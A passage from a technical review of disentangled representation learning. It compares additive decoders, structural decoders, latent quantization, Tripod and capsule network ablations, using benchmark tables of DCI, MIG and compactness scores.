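- One can get from any factor combination in the training data to any other by gradual changes that stay within the data. Otherwise two blocks could swap roles between separate regions.

The factors do not have to be independent. In one experiment, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half of the picture. Over ten runs, the additive decoder's codes scored 91.5 out of 100 for how well they matched the true heights, compared with 70.6 for an unrestricted decoder, although both reconstructed the images with very small errors. When each ball could also move sideways, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. The additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, because it only had to add two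 images it could already draw. Unlike separating the factors, this extrapolation requires a restriction on how the decoder behaves outside the training data.

A penalty can impose the same restriction. William Peebles and co-authors had proposed penalising the decoder's mixed second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one coordinate depends on another. Lachapelle and colleagues show that these derivatives are zero exactly when the decoder is additive. The architecture guarantees additivity from the start, while the penalty only approaches it, but the theorem does not depend on how the decoder became additive.

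Jack Brady and co-authors had proved a related result earlier in 2023 for compositional decoders, in which each pixel depends on only one block at a time, though not necessarily the same block for every image. Lachapelle and colleagues show that every sufficiently smooth compositional decoder is additive, but not every additive decoder is compositional. For example, a decoder that draws two overlapping spots of light by adding their brightness is additive but not compositional, because the shared pixels depend on both spots. Brady's result requires less smoothness, so neither theorem covers every case the other does.

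In 2024, Brady and co-authors generalised both conditions with the principle that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects, which they called interaction asymmetry. The simplest version allows no interaction between objects within a pixel, which gives compositional decoders, and the next gives additive ones. A third version allows products of two factors from different objects but nothing more complex. This covers more kinds of image but also permits the term ab, so the pixel with brightness p² no longer excludes the rotated code. A pixel with brightness p³ still excludes it, because the rotated code produces terms such as a²b, which this version does not allow. Images therefore have to be more complex to determine the code when the decoder can represent more.

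### Where real images break the assumptions

Occlusion is the most obvious problem. When one ball passes in front of another, it hides part of the ball behind, so the image is not the sum of two separate images. Lachapelle and colleagues left such images out of their two-dimensional experiment and state that additive decoders cannot model them. Compositional decoders have trouble at the edges, where a pixel can depend on both objects. Shadows and reflections also make one object's appearance depend on another. If a scene is purely a product of its parts, taking logarithms turns it into a sum, but a photograph usually combines sums and products.

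Identical objects violate the requirement that different factor values give different images, since swapping two identical balls changes the factors but not the image. The theory also does not cover scenes with a varying number of objects. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which is unrealistic for photographs, and gives no bound on how much entanglement a small reconstruction error allows.

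The decoders used in practice do not fit the theory exactly either. Most object-centric methods that train on pixels, including Slot Attention, combine the objects' images using masks that sum to 1 at each pixel. Each mask then depends on all the objects, so the decoder is not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that the simpler theory still captures part of why these methods work, but they have not proved it.

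Even when every assumption holds, the theorem identifies only the blocks, not the coordinates inside them. A block for one ball could hold its height and horizontal position, or any smooth one-to-one mixture of the two. Giving every factor its own block avoids this problem for the heights of two balls, but not for the position and size of a single square. Which pixels change when the square grows depends on where it is, so the image is not a sum of a position image and a size image. Additivity can therefore separate objects that do not overlap, but it is the wrong restriction for separating the properties of one object, which a readable capsule vector would need.

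## Benchmark comparisons of architecture and regularisation

The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't predict how well a particular method will do on a particular set of images. To measure that, researchers train several methods on images with known factors and score the codes. Locatello and colleagues ran a very large comparison of this kind, limited to penalty-based methods, for the 2019 paper that contains their impossibility theorem. Later papers included architectural methods, but their comparisons were smaller and their authors trained the baselines themselves.

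### Six penalties and 12,600 models

The six methods in the 2019 experiment are variational autoencoders with different penalties: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information into the code during training, and both versions of DIP-VAE penalise codes whose overall distribution departs from one with independent coordinates. Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six penalty strengths on each of seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The data sets were dSprites, three versions of it with random colours or altered backgrounds, Shapes3D, smallNORB and Cars3D.

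"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested how well each model's settings predicted its disentanglement score. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good run with a badly chosen penalty strength often beat a bad run with a well-chosen one, so a poor result from a single FactorVAE run is weak evidence about the method.

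Good runs are hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with the reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation, and found no clear pattern. They also tested whether good settings transfer. With the same data set and metric but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the metric also changed.

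The penalties mostly act on the VAE's noisy samples, but researchers usually take the encoder's means as the code. The same study found that, on the coloured version of dSprites, stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the means directly. One possible reason for the difference is that noise hides small, correlated movements in coordinates that the network barely uses. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the means are independent.

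Every model used the same convolutional network and a ten-dimensional representation. The comparison between penalties is therefore fair, but it does not show how much the architecture matters.

### Coordinates that enter at different depths

Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2020), in *Structure by Architecture*, tested whether an autoencoder can separate factors with no penalty at all. Their structural decoder changes where the code enters the network. An ordinary decoder receives the whole code at its first layer. A structural decoder cuts the code into segments and feeds each one in at a different depth. There, a small network turns the segment into a scale z<sub>s</sub> and a bias z<sub>b</sub>, which change the features x at every position p of the image in the same way:

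$$x_p \leftarrow z_s \, x_p + z_b$$

The early segments pass through many more layers than the last ones, so they can control complicated properties such as shape and viewpoint, while the last segments suit simple properties such as colour. Training minimises only the reconstruction error.

This design restricts the rotations that were possible in a capsule. Each segment of the code has its own small network, so the decoder has no shared first layer that could undo a rotation of the whole code. If a segment has two coordinates, its network can still undo a rotation of that pair. The scores on Shapes3D fit this reasoning. A code of 12 segments with one coordinate each had a DCI disentanglement of 0.999 and a MIG of 0.586, while a code of six segments with two coordinates each had 0.815 and 0.133.

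The table lists DCI disentanglement first and MIG second. MPI3D shows a robot arm moving an object, in a simplified rendering ("toy"), a realistic simulation and real photographs.

| Network | Shapes3D | MPI3D toy | MPI3D simulated | MPI3D real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural decoder, 12 segments | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.12 |
| Same, but every layer gets the whole code | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.03 |
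| Ladder VAE, 12 levels | 0.83 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| Ladder VAE, 6 levels | 0.79 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.33 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.05 |
| VAE | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| β-VAE | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.02 |

The second row is the most informative comparison. Its network has the same layers at the same depths and differs only in which coordinates reach which layer, but it scores 0.27 instead of 1.00 on DCI for Shapes3D. This is strong evidence that an architectural restriction can separate factors by itself, at least in simple rendered images.

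Like the structural decoder, the ladder VAE feeds segments in at different depths, but it keeps the VAE penalty. It has the higher MIG on Shapes3D, and its six-level version scores higher on both measures on the real photographs. The penalty may be helping there, but the ladder also differs in other ways, such as its encoder and how it inserts the segments. The structural decoder's DCI score falls from 1.00 on the simplest images to 0.31 on the photographs.

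Leeb and colleagues also trained a structural decoder on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Changing an early quarter of the code mostly altered facial features and expression, and changing a late quarter altered colour and lighting. They chose these descriptions by looking at the images. They concede that the design does not separate the factors into single coordinates, so an interpreter would know only roughly where in the code to look for a property.

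### Codes on a grid

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, restrict each coordinate of the code to its own learned list of ten numbers. The network replaces each coordinate of the encoder's output with the nearest number on its list. The code has twice as many coordinates as the data have factors. Shapes3D has six factors, so its code has 12 coordinates and 10<sup>12</sup> possible values, built from only 120 numbers. They hope the easiest solution for the decoder to learn will be one that gives each number a fixed meaning.

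A grid excludes ordinary rotations of the code. Suppose two factors each have ten evenly spaced values. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to their sum and difference, each of which takes 19 values, but the grid allows only ten values per coordinate.

The grid still allows some mixtures of the factors. For example, if each factor's values are numbered from 0 to 9, a code can keep the first factor and replace the second with the last digit of their sum. Each code still corresponds to one pair of factor values. If the original factors are independent and all their values are equally common, the same is true of the code's two coordinates, even though the second mixes both factors. A decoder could learn this code, but it would have to undo the wrap-around from 9 to 0.

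To discourage such complicated solutions, Hsu and colleagues use unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images will be close to the true one. The method therefore relies on regularisation as well as architecture, though weight decay acts on the weights, whereas the penalties above act on the code.

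The tests used Shapes3D, the real version of MPI3D, and two sets of rendered scenes, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. The scores measure DCI disentanglement. The VQ-VAE in the table also makes the code discrete, but it picks whole vectors from a shared list instead of single numbers.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
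| β-VAE | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The quantised autoencoder's average fell from 0.59 to 0.49 without the strong weight decay, which was still above every other method in the table, and to 0.52 when all coordinates shared one list of numbers. Adding the grid to the image generator InfoGAN also made its codes more disentangled.

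Two metrics meant to measure how far each factor is confined to one coordinate ranked β-TCVAE and the grid in opposite orders. On a new metric based on mutual information, Hsu and colleagues found that β-TCVAE scored 0.59 and the grid 0.50. They attribute β-TCVAE's higher score to the total correlation penalty, which in effect rewards compact codes. On DCI completeness, β-TCVAE scored 0.27 and the grid 0.47. The grid's lead is therefore most reliable on the question of which factor a given coordinate stands for.

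Hsu and colleagues themselves raise the most serious doubt, that their method may suit the benchmarks better than real-world data because the factors in these data sets take a limited number of values, just like the coordinates of their code. They reply that the network could also represent factors with up to 40 values by spreading them over several coordinates, which keeps the information but makes the code harder to read. They also admit that they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

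### Adding penalties to the grid

A year later, *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combined the grid with a penalty on total correlation, as in β-TCVAE, and with William Peebles and co-authors' penalty on mixed second derivatives, which favours additive decoders.

Simply putting the three together achieved almost nothing. The average DCI disentanglement was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the grid alone. Part of the problem is that a network can reduce the derivative penalty without changing any image. Suppose a pixel has the brightness z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, so that its mixed derivative is 1. If the encoder doubles both coordinates and the decoder divides their product by four, the pixel stays the same, but the derivative falls to 1/4 and its square to 1/16. Tripod's version of the penalty is a ratio:

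$$\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(H_{ij}\, \sigma_i \sigma_j\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} \left(H_{ij}\, \sigma_i \sigma_j\right)^2}$$

Here H<sub>ij</sub> is the second derivative with respect to coordinates i and j, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the spread of coordinate i. In the example, the ratio is 1 before and after the rescaling, so rescaling gives the network no advantage. Hsu and colleagues also fixed the grid's values in advance, with 12 per coordinate, which removed two terms from the loss. They also adapted the total correlation penalty to codes without noise.

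The table gives averages over the same four data sets. InfoM, a metric from the 2023 paper, uses mutual information to measure how far each coordinate depends on only one factor.

| Model | InfoM | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Grid alone (2023 version) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Simple combination of all three | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Tripod without the derivative penalty | 0.70 | 0.56 |
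| Tripod without the total correlation penalty | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tripod with 144 values per coordinate | 0.56 | 0.51 |

All three components help on average, and loosening the grid hurts performance most. Some data sets are exceptions, such as Falcor3D, where removing the total correlation penalty raised the DCI score from 0.49 to 0.52. The derivative penalty makes each training step about 2.5 times slower.

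These results suggest that architecture and penalties are complementary. The grid limits which codes are possible, and the penalties favour some of those codes over others. The derivative penalty is also more flexible than a strictly additive architecture, which cannot separate the position and size of one square. The penalty discourages interaction between coordinates but still allows some where the images require it.

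### Why scores from different papers do not match

It would be useful to rank the structural decoder against the grid, but neither of the quantisation papers tests a structural decoder. Comparing scores across papers doesn't work either, as the DCI disentanglement of the same methods on the same data set shows:

| Method on Shapes3D | Leeb and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues, 2023 | Hsu and colleagues, 2024 |
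|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.11 | – |
| β-VAE | 0.20 | 0.61 | – |
| β-TCVAE | – | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Quantised autoencoder | – | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In the first column, β-VAE does worse than an autoencoder with no penalty, but in the second it does more than five times as well. The papers used different networks and may have computed the metric differently. They also chose the penalty strengths differently. Leeb and colleagues set β to 2, while the 2023 paper tuned it for each data set.

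Even the two quantisation papers, which share a first author, report different advantages for the grid. Its average lead over β-TCVAE was 0.28 in the 2023 paper and 0.11 in the 2024 paper, which used a different network and evaluation procedure. On Falcor3D, β-TCVAE was slightly ahead in the later paper. Such differences between the papers are as large as many of those between methods. They also give some evidence about the effect of changing the network, which the 2019 experiment could not measure because it used one network throughout.

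The use of labels also complicates these comparisons. Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should not tune an unsupervised method with disentanglement metrics, because the metrics need labels that the method is supposed to do without. Hsu and colleagues report results for Tripod and its baselines from the stage of training with the highest InfoM. This treats all the methods alike, but a user without labels could not select a stage this way.

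### A capsule network with a penalty

Hu and Liu (2022), in *β-CapsNet*, added a penalty to the 2017 capsule network and claim better disentanglement than the plain capsule network, β-VAE and β-TCVAE. They start from the KL term of a β-VAE and treat the capsule's vector v as the mean. Because squashing and routing make the spread hard to control, they then drop the terms that contain it. The loss becomes

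$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k L_k + \alpha\, L_{\text{rec}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\|v\|^2 - 1\right)$$

where L<sub>k</sub> is the margin loss for class k and L<sub>rec</sub> is the reconstruction error. The −1 is constant and has no effect on training, so the new term only penalises the squared length of the vector.

There are two theoretical reasons to doubt that this term separates factors. First, it depends only on the vector's length, so the capsule is as free to rotate as before, and Hu and Liu removed the separate noise that breaks this symmetry in a β-VAE. Second, without noise, a short vector can carry as much information as a long one, because the decoder can scale it up again. Hu and Liu found that reconstructions stayed almost equally sharp as β rose, and they count this as an advantage over β-VAE. The same result would also be expected if the penalty barely limited the information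 in the code.

The penalty conflicts with the margin loss, which penalises the correct capsule for any length below 0.9. Ignoring reconstruction, the sum of (0.9 − ℓ)² and βℓ²/2 is smallest at ℓ = 1.8/(2 + β), which is only 0.36 for β = 3, the value Hu and Liu used on labelled data. In their experiments, accuracy was close to the plain network's at β = 0.01 and declined gradually as β increased.

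The evidence for disentanglement consists of perturbation tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, rendered chairs and CelebA. Hu and Liu measured accuracy and the terms of the loss, but reported no MIG, DCI or other disentanglement score. In their images, the plain capsule network changes a digit's thickness and angle together, while β-CapsNet changes them more separately. On CelebA, they identified 11 recognisable properties among 16 coordinates and say β-VAE found six. They note that β-TCVAE separated the chairs' viewing angle better.

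Without a score, it is hard to know how typical these pictures are. The 2019 experiment found large differences between seeds, which a few chosen rows of images cannot show. The version for labelled data also has smaller capsules than the 2017 network and a different decoder, which receives the correct capsule but not its class. The change of decoder may well matter more than the penalty. In the 2017 network, one coordinate can mean width for a 4 and slant for a 7, because the decoder's input identifies the digit. A decoder shared by all classes encourages the network to use each coordinate the same way for every digit.

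The class-specific meaning of coordinates also makes capsule networks in general harder to score. A metric computed over all the images would count a coordinate as entangled if its meaning changed from class to class, so one would have to score each class separately or use a shared decoder. Finding suitable data is less of a problem, because smallNORB has labels for angle, height and lighting. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported their matrix capsules' error rate on it, and Locatello and colleagues used it to score VAEs. But none of the benchmark comparisons above includes a capsule network, so they provide no basis for ranking capsules against β-VAE, structural decoders or the grid.

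### Equivariance and the training task

Capsules are meant to be equivariant, and a study of molecules offers a test of whether built-in equivariance helps to separate factors. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) examined ten trained networks that predict molecular properties, some equivariant to rotations of the molecule and others invariant. The two factors are composition (which atoms a molecule contains) and geometry (how they are arranged).

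Steier took each network's code for 2,000 small molecules and used linear regression to remove everything that composition could predict. He then trained another linear model to predict a property of the molecule from what was left. The main property was the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron orbitals that depends strongly on geometry. The score is R², the share of the variation in the gap that the linear model explains. These networks all learned from the same collection of molecules:

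| Network | Type | Trained to predict the gap | Trained to predict energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Equivariant | 0.533 | 0.310 |
| ViSNet | Equivariant | 0.513 | – |
| MACE | Equivariant | 0.439 | 0.081 to 0.101 |
| SchNet | Invariant | – | 0.262 |
| DimeNet++ | Invariant | – | 0.240 |

Changing only the training task worsened PaiNN's result by 0.22 and MACE's by at least 0.34. When trained on energy, the equivariant MACE did worse than both invariant networks. Steier concludes that the task matters more than the architecture, and that equivariance can help alongside a suitable task but cannot replace one.

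The table clearly shows that equivariance doesn't guarantee a separation, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the task matters more. Among the networks trained on energy, PaiNN and MACE differ by 0.21 to 0.23, which is about the size of the task's effect on PaiNN. No invariant network was trained to predict the gap, so the effect of equivariance under that task is unknown.

It is also unsurprising that a network trained to predict the gap makes the gap easy to read. For the three other properties that Steier tested, the energy-trained PaiNN scored higher, for example 0.248 against 0.188 for vibrational energy. The training task seems to determine which geometric property is easy to read, rather than whether composition and geometry are separate in general.

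The architecture did affect where information went in one network, a version of MACE trained on millions of structures. It keeps scalars, which do not change when the structure rotates, separate from vectors, which rotate with it. A linear model predicted the gap better from the scalars (0.76 against 0.34) and the dipole moment, which has a direction, better from the vectors (0.59 against 0.38). ViSNet also has both kinds of channel, but its vectors contained almost no information about the gap (0.02, compared with 0.88 for its scalars). As with capsules, providing separate channels did not determine how training would use them.

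Steier's separation is also only linear. When he replaced the linear model with decision trees, they recovered the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from codes that were supposed to have lost it, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Composition was still in the code, but in a form that a linear model could not use.

### Do higher scores bring other benefits?

Researchers have often argued that a model trained on a disentangled code should need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the true factors from each code. They divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a ratio near 1 means the classifier loses little accuracy with less data. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably correlated with higher ratios. They were correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, but Locatello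 and colleagues point out that some metrics may partly measure how much information a code contains. They also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that they did not test whether the codes were easier for people to interpret.

Steier reports an apparently opposite result, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separation because PaiNN had already learned the gap from labelled molecules. The linear model reached an R² of 0.296 on the gap-trained PaiNN's codes with 50 molecules, compared with 0.262 on SchNet's codes with 2,000.

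A disentangled code might also help a network handle images unlike those it was trained on. Leeb and colleagues trained autoencoders on Shapes3D without one of the four object shapes, the ball, and measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed images with balls. In another test, they left out the most extreme viewing angles. The table gives the squared reconstruction error, multiplied by 1,000. The DCI scores are from their main experiment, in which the networks were trained on all the shapes and angles.

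| Network | DCI disentanglement | Error on unseen shape | Error on unseen angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural decoder, 12 segments | 1.00 | 13.21 | 4.88 |
| Ladder VAE, 12 levels | 0.83 | 18.37 | 6.91 |
| VAE | 0.44 | 12.97 | 5.17 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.33 | 11.81 | 4.98 |
| β-VAE | 0.20 | 15.49 | 5.70 |

The structural decoder had a nearly perfect score, yet it did slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder on the new shape and about equally well on the new angles. The networks typically drew a cylinder instead of the ball. Training only the decoder further, on images that included balls, cut the structural decoder's error to 0.42, whereas training only the encoder further reduced it only to 7.7. The main obstacle was that the decoder had never learned to draw a ball, which no arrangement of the code can fix.

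Testing a network on new combinations of familiar values is fairer than testing it on a new value, such as a shape it has never seen. A network that has seen red balls and blue cubes, and has separate codes for colour and shape, can already represent both "red" and "cube" when it is tested on a red cube. The high scores of the grid and Tripod don't show how they would do on such a test, because Hsu and colleagues trained on the complete data sets, with every combination included. Leeb and colleagues came closer to this test when they built new codes by taking each segment from a different training image. On most data sets, the structural decoder produced better images from these mixed codes than the baselines did. On CelebA, the best images came from the network that sends the whole code to every layer, which had low disentanglement scores on the rendered images. Leeb and colleagues suggest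 that it did best because it reconstructs faces more accurately in general.

The additive decoder of Lachapelle and colleagues is still the clearest success with unseen combinations of factors, and it depended on the restriction on the decoder as well as on a disentangled code.

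## Ablations of capsule network components

The benchmark comparisons left capsules out, so the evidence about capsules comes largely from ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and measure the effect. The 2017 capsule network differs from an ordinary convolutional network in several ways, and the best known of these, routing, may not be the one that helps.

### The original claims

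Sabour and colleagues supported their claim of readable coordinates with a perturbation test. They changed one number at a time in the correct digit's capsule, in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to 0.25. Some numbers changed the stroke thickness, skew or width, and others changed only one part of a digit. In a 6, for example, one number controlled the length of the upper stroke and another the size of the loop. Two of the six examples they show are labelled "scale and thickness" and "width and translation", so even the selected coordinates did not all represent a single property.

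*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) also compares the accuracy of a capsule network and a convolutional baseline. Both were trained on shifted MNIST digits until they recognised about 99.2% of ordinary test digits. On AffNIST, which also rotates, scales and shears the digits, the capsule network scored 79% and the baseline 66%. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network with twice as many weights. It could also redraw the two digits separately, although the boxes around them overlapped by 80% on average. On smallNORB, its error rate was 2.7%, which matrix capsules with EM routing later lowered to 1.4%. Other researchers treated these claims as established. For example, *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) credits dynamic routing with disentangled representations and EM routing with good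 generalisation to new viewpoints.

The 2017 paper contains a small ablation of its own. With a single pass, the coupling coefficients keep their equal starting values, so the network has no routing in any real sense. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with five training runs per network. These are the error rates on MNIST:

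| Network | Sabour and colleagues | Punjabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 0.39% | 0.49% |
| Capsules, neither routing nor reconstruction | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| Capsules, reconstruction only | 0.29% | 0.33% |
| Capsules, routing only | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| Capsules, routing and reconstruction | 0.25% | 0.28% |

Without the reconstruction loss, routing did not help in either experiment. With it, routing lowered the error by 0.04 or 0.05 percentage points, or four to five of the 10,000 test digits. The evidence for routing is stronger on overlapping digits, where using three routing passes instead of one cut the error of Sabour and colleagues' network from 7.5% to 5.2%.

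### Five components, one at a time

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) extended this to five components: routing, the separate vote matrices for each primary capsule, squashing, the margin loss and the class-conditional reconstruction. For AffNIST, they started from a simplified capsule network with no routing and the same vote matrices for all primary capsules. For overlapping digits, they started from the full 2017 design. The table shows accuracy with and without each component.

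| Component | AffNIST, with | AffNIST, without | Overlapping digits, with | Overlapping digits, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.07% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 90.07% |
| Separate vote matrices | 80.49% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 86.44% |
| Squashing | 93.55% | 80.42% | 93.26% | 87.24% |
| Reconstruction | 93.55% | 93.49% | 93.26% | 90.17% |
| Margin loss (instead of cross-entropy) | 93.55% | 94.67% | 93.26% | 91.19% |

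On AffNIST, routing reduced accuracy by about 3 points and separate matrices reduced it by about 13. Only squashing clearly helped, partly because without it the network has trouble producing the lengths the margin loss requires, even for its training images.

Shared matrices help because they turn the votes into a form of pooling. If every primary capsule uses the same matrix W<sub>j</sub> for digit j and all N votes count equally, their average is

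$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_j u_i = W_j \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\right)$$

The network could just as well average the capsules over the whole image first and then apply the matrix. Convolutional networks often end with this averaging step, called global average pooling, but the baseline in the 2017 paper did not. Gu and colleagues therefore built a plain network from the capsule network's two convolutional layers, global average pooling and one output layer. It reached 94.11% accuracy on AffNIST with 5.3 million weights, compared with 79% and 13.5 million for the capsule network. Later capsule designs had come closer, including matrix capsules at 93.1%.

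Of the networks compared here, the one that pools over the entire image recognises transformed digits best. This is compatible with Hinton's criticism that pooling loses the positions of parts, because AffNIST accuracy does not show whether a network's code is equivariant, meaning it tracks the transformation, or invariant, meaning it ignores it.

The original comparison also used 9×9 filters for the capsule network but 5×5 filters for the baseline. Gu and colleagues trained the networks with several filter sizes, and the table shows their rounded accuracy on AffNIST.

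| Filter size | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 61% | 70% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Original type of baseline | 65% | 66% | 67% | – | – |
| Network with global average pooling | 87% | 91% | 92% | 94% | 91% |

Filter size seems to explain only part of the capsule network's lead over the baseline, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it accounts for the lead. The lead shrinks from 13 points to 4 when both networks use 5×5 filters, but it is 9 points when both use 7×7 filters, because the larger filters hardly helped the baseline. Something else in the capsule network must make use of the larger filters.

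On overlapping digits, every component helped, including routing. Gu and colleagues attribute this to capacity, the range of functions a network can fit. Their training figures agree, since removing routing lowered accuracy on the training images from 94.03% to 90.28%, about as much as on the test images. Global average pooling does badly here because it merges the features of both digits. But a convolutional network with fully connected layers and large filters reached 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. (The capsule figure is higher than in the table above, probably because the ablations used a smaller training set.)

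Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network performed best on every task. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2022) nevertheless repeats the general conclusion that capsule networks do not outperform convolutional ones and that routing can make capsule networks less robust.

### A score for readable coordinates

Accuracy says little about whether a person can read the code, so Gu and colleagues also tried to measure what the perturbation test had only illustrated. Their compactness score shows how far the effect of one factor is concentrated in a few coordinates. For a factor such as rotation, the calculation has four steps:

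1. Make a series of copies of one image, rotated by different angles.
2. Run them through the network and keep the vector of the correct class.
3. Compute the variance of each coordinate over the series, and divide it by the sum of all the variances to get the coordinate's share p<sub>d</sub>.
4. Compute the KL divergence between these shares and an even split.

For D coordinates, the last step is

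$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d \ln\left(D\, p_d\right)$$

and the final score is the average over all the images. In this example, a capsule has four coordinates and the series has three images:

| Coordinate | −20° | 0° | 20° | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0267 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

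The score is 0.8 × ln 3.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 = 0.89. The score would be ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four coordinates, if only the first coordinate changed, and 0 if all four changed equally.

Gu and colleagues compared four networks on MNIST. The simplest is a convolutional network with 160 activations, which one branch uses to predict the class and another uses to reconstruct the image. The second network divides the activations into ten groups of 16, one per digit, and gives the decoder only the correct digit's group. The third also squashes the vectors and uses their lengths as class probabilities, which makes it equivalent to a capsule network without routing. The fourth is the full capsule network, with routing.

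| Network | Rotation | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Scale | Horizontal shear | Vertical shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with reconstruction | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Class-conditional reconstruction | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 | 0.0058 | 0.0022 |
| Same, with squashing | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.3192 | 0.0146 | 0.0476 | 0.0506 |
| Same, with routing (capsule network) | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 | 0.0026 | 0.0098 | 0.0021 |

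Adding class-conditional reconstruction raised all six scores. Adding squashing raised them further, by a factor of about 100 for vertical shifts. Adding routing then lowered them all, by factors of 5 to 24. For rotation, scale and vertical shear, the full capsule network did about as well as, or worse than, the network with only class-conditional reconstruction. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the readable coordinates to reconstruction and squashing, not routing.

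The perturbation tests supported the same conclusion. Changing one number in the capsule network's representation by up to 0.2 altered its reconstructed images. Gu and colleagues had to widen the range to 8 in each direction for the ordinary convolutional networks, and even then no single number had a clear effect in the plain one.

Gu and colleagues speculate that both components restrict the code. When the decoder receives all 160 activations, any of them can encode information about a digit's position. When it receives only the correct group, 16 numbers must encode everything about the digit except its class, and the codes of different classes stay separate. Squashing then confines each vector to a ball of radius 1, so small changes in the vector would have to affect the reconstruction. However, each step in the comparison also changed something else. For example, the second network has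 no separate output layer, and the third derives its class probabilities from lengths instead of sums.

The rotation argument from the theory holds with or without routing, so neither component makes the loss fix the coordinates. But the compactness score changes when the code is rotated, so it could vary between runs. If a factor affects only one of four coordinates, the score is 1.39, and rotating that coordinate 45 degrees with a second one lowers it to 0.69. Gu and colleagues averaged over five runs but did not report the spread of these scores.

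The scores are also low in absolute terms. With 16 coordinates, the maximum is ln 16 = 2.77, and the best result is 0.32. A code would score 0.32 if one coordinate had a third of the variance and the other 15 shared the rest equally. The capsule network's 0.0464 for vertical shifts corresponds to the largest coordinate having about 15% of the variance, compared with 6% in an even split.

Chance is a more demanding baseline. If shifting the digit moved its vector along a straight line in a random direction, the score would average about 0.67, because some coordinates would happen to lie closer to that direction than others. Every network in the table scored lower, so none of these results shows that training reserved a coordinate for a factor. The low scores suggest that the vectors follow curved paths, which spread the variance over several directions. Routing may have made the paths more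 curved without making the coordinates less aligned with the factors.

The score is also computed for one factor at a time. If the same coordinate is the only one that changes when the digit rotates and when it moves up, both factors get the maximum score, even though the coordinate mixes them. Compactness is therefore closer to DCI completeness than to DCI disentanglement. The shares from step 3 would be enough to check whether different factors use different coordinates, but the published scores don't show which coordinates changed.

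### Routing against equal weights

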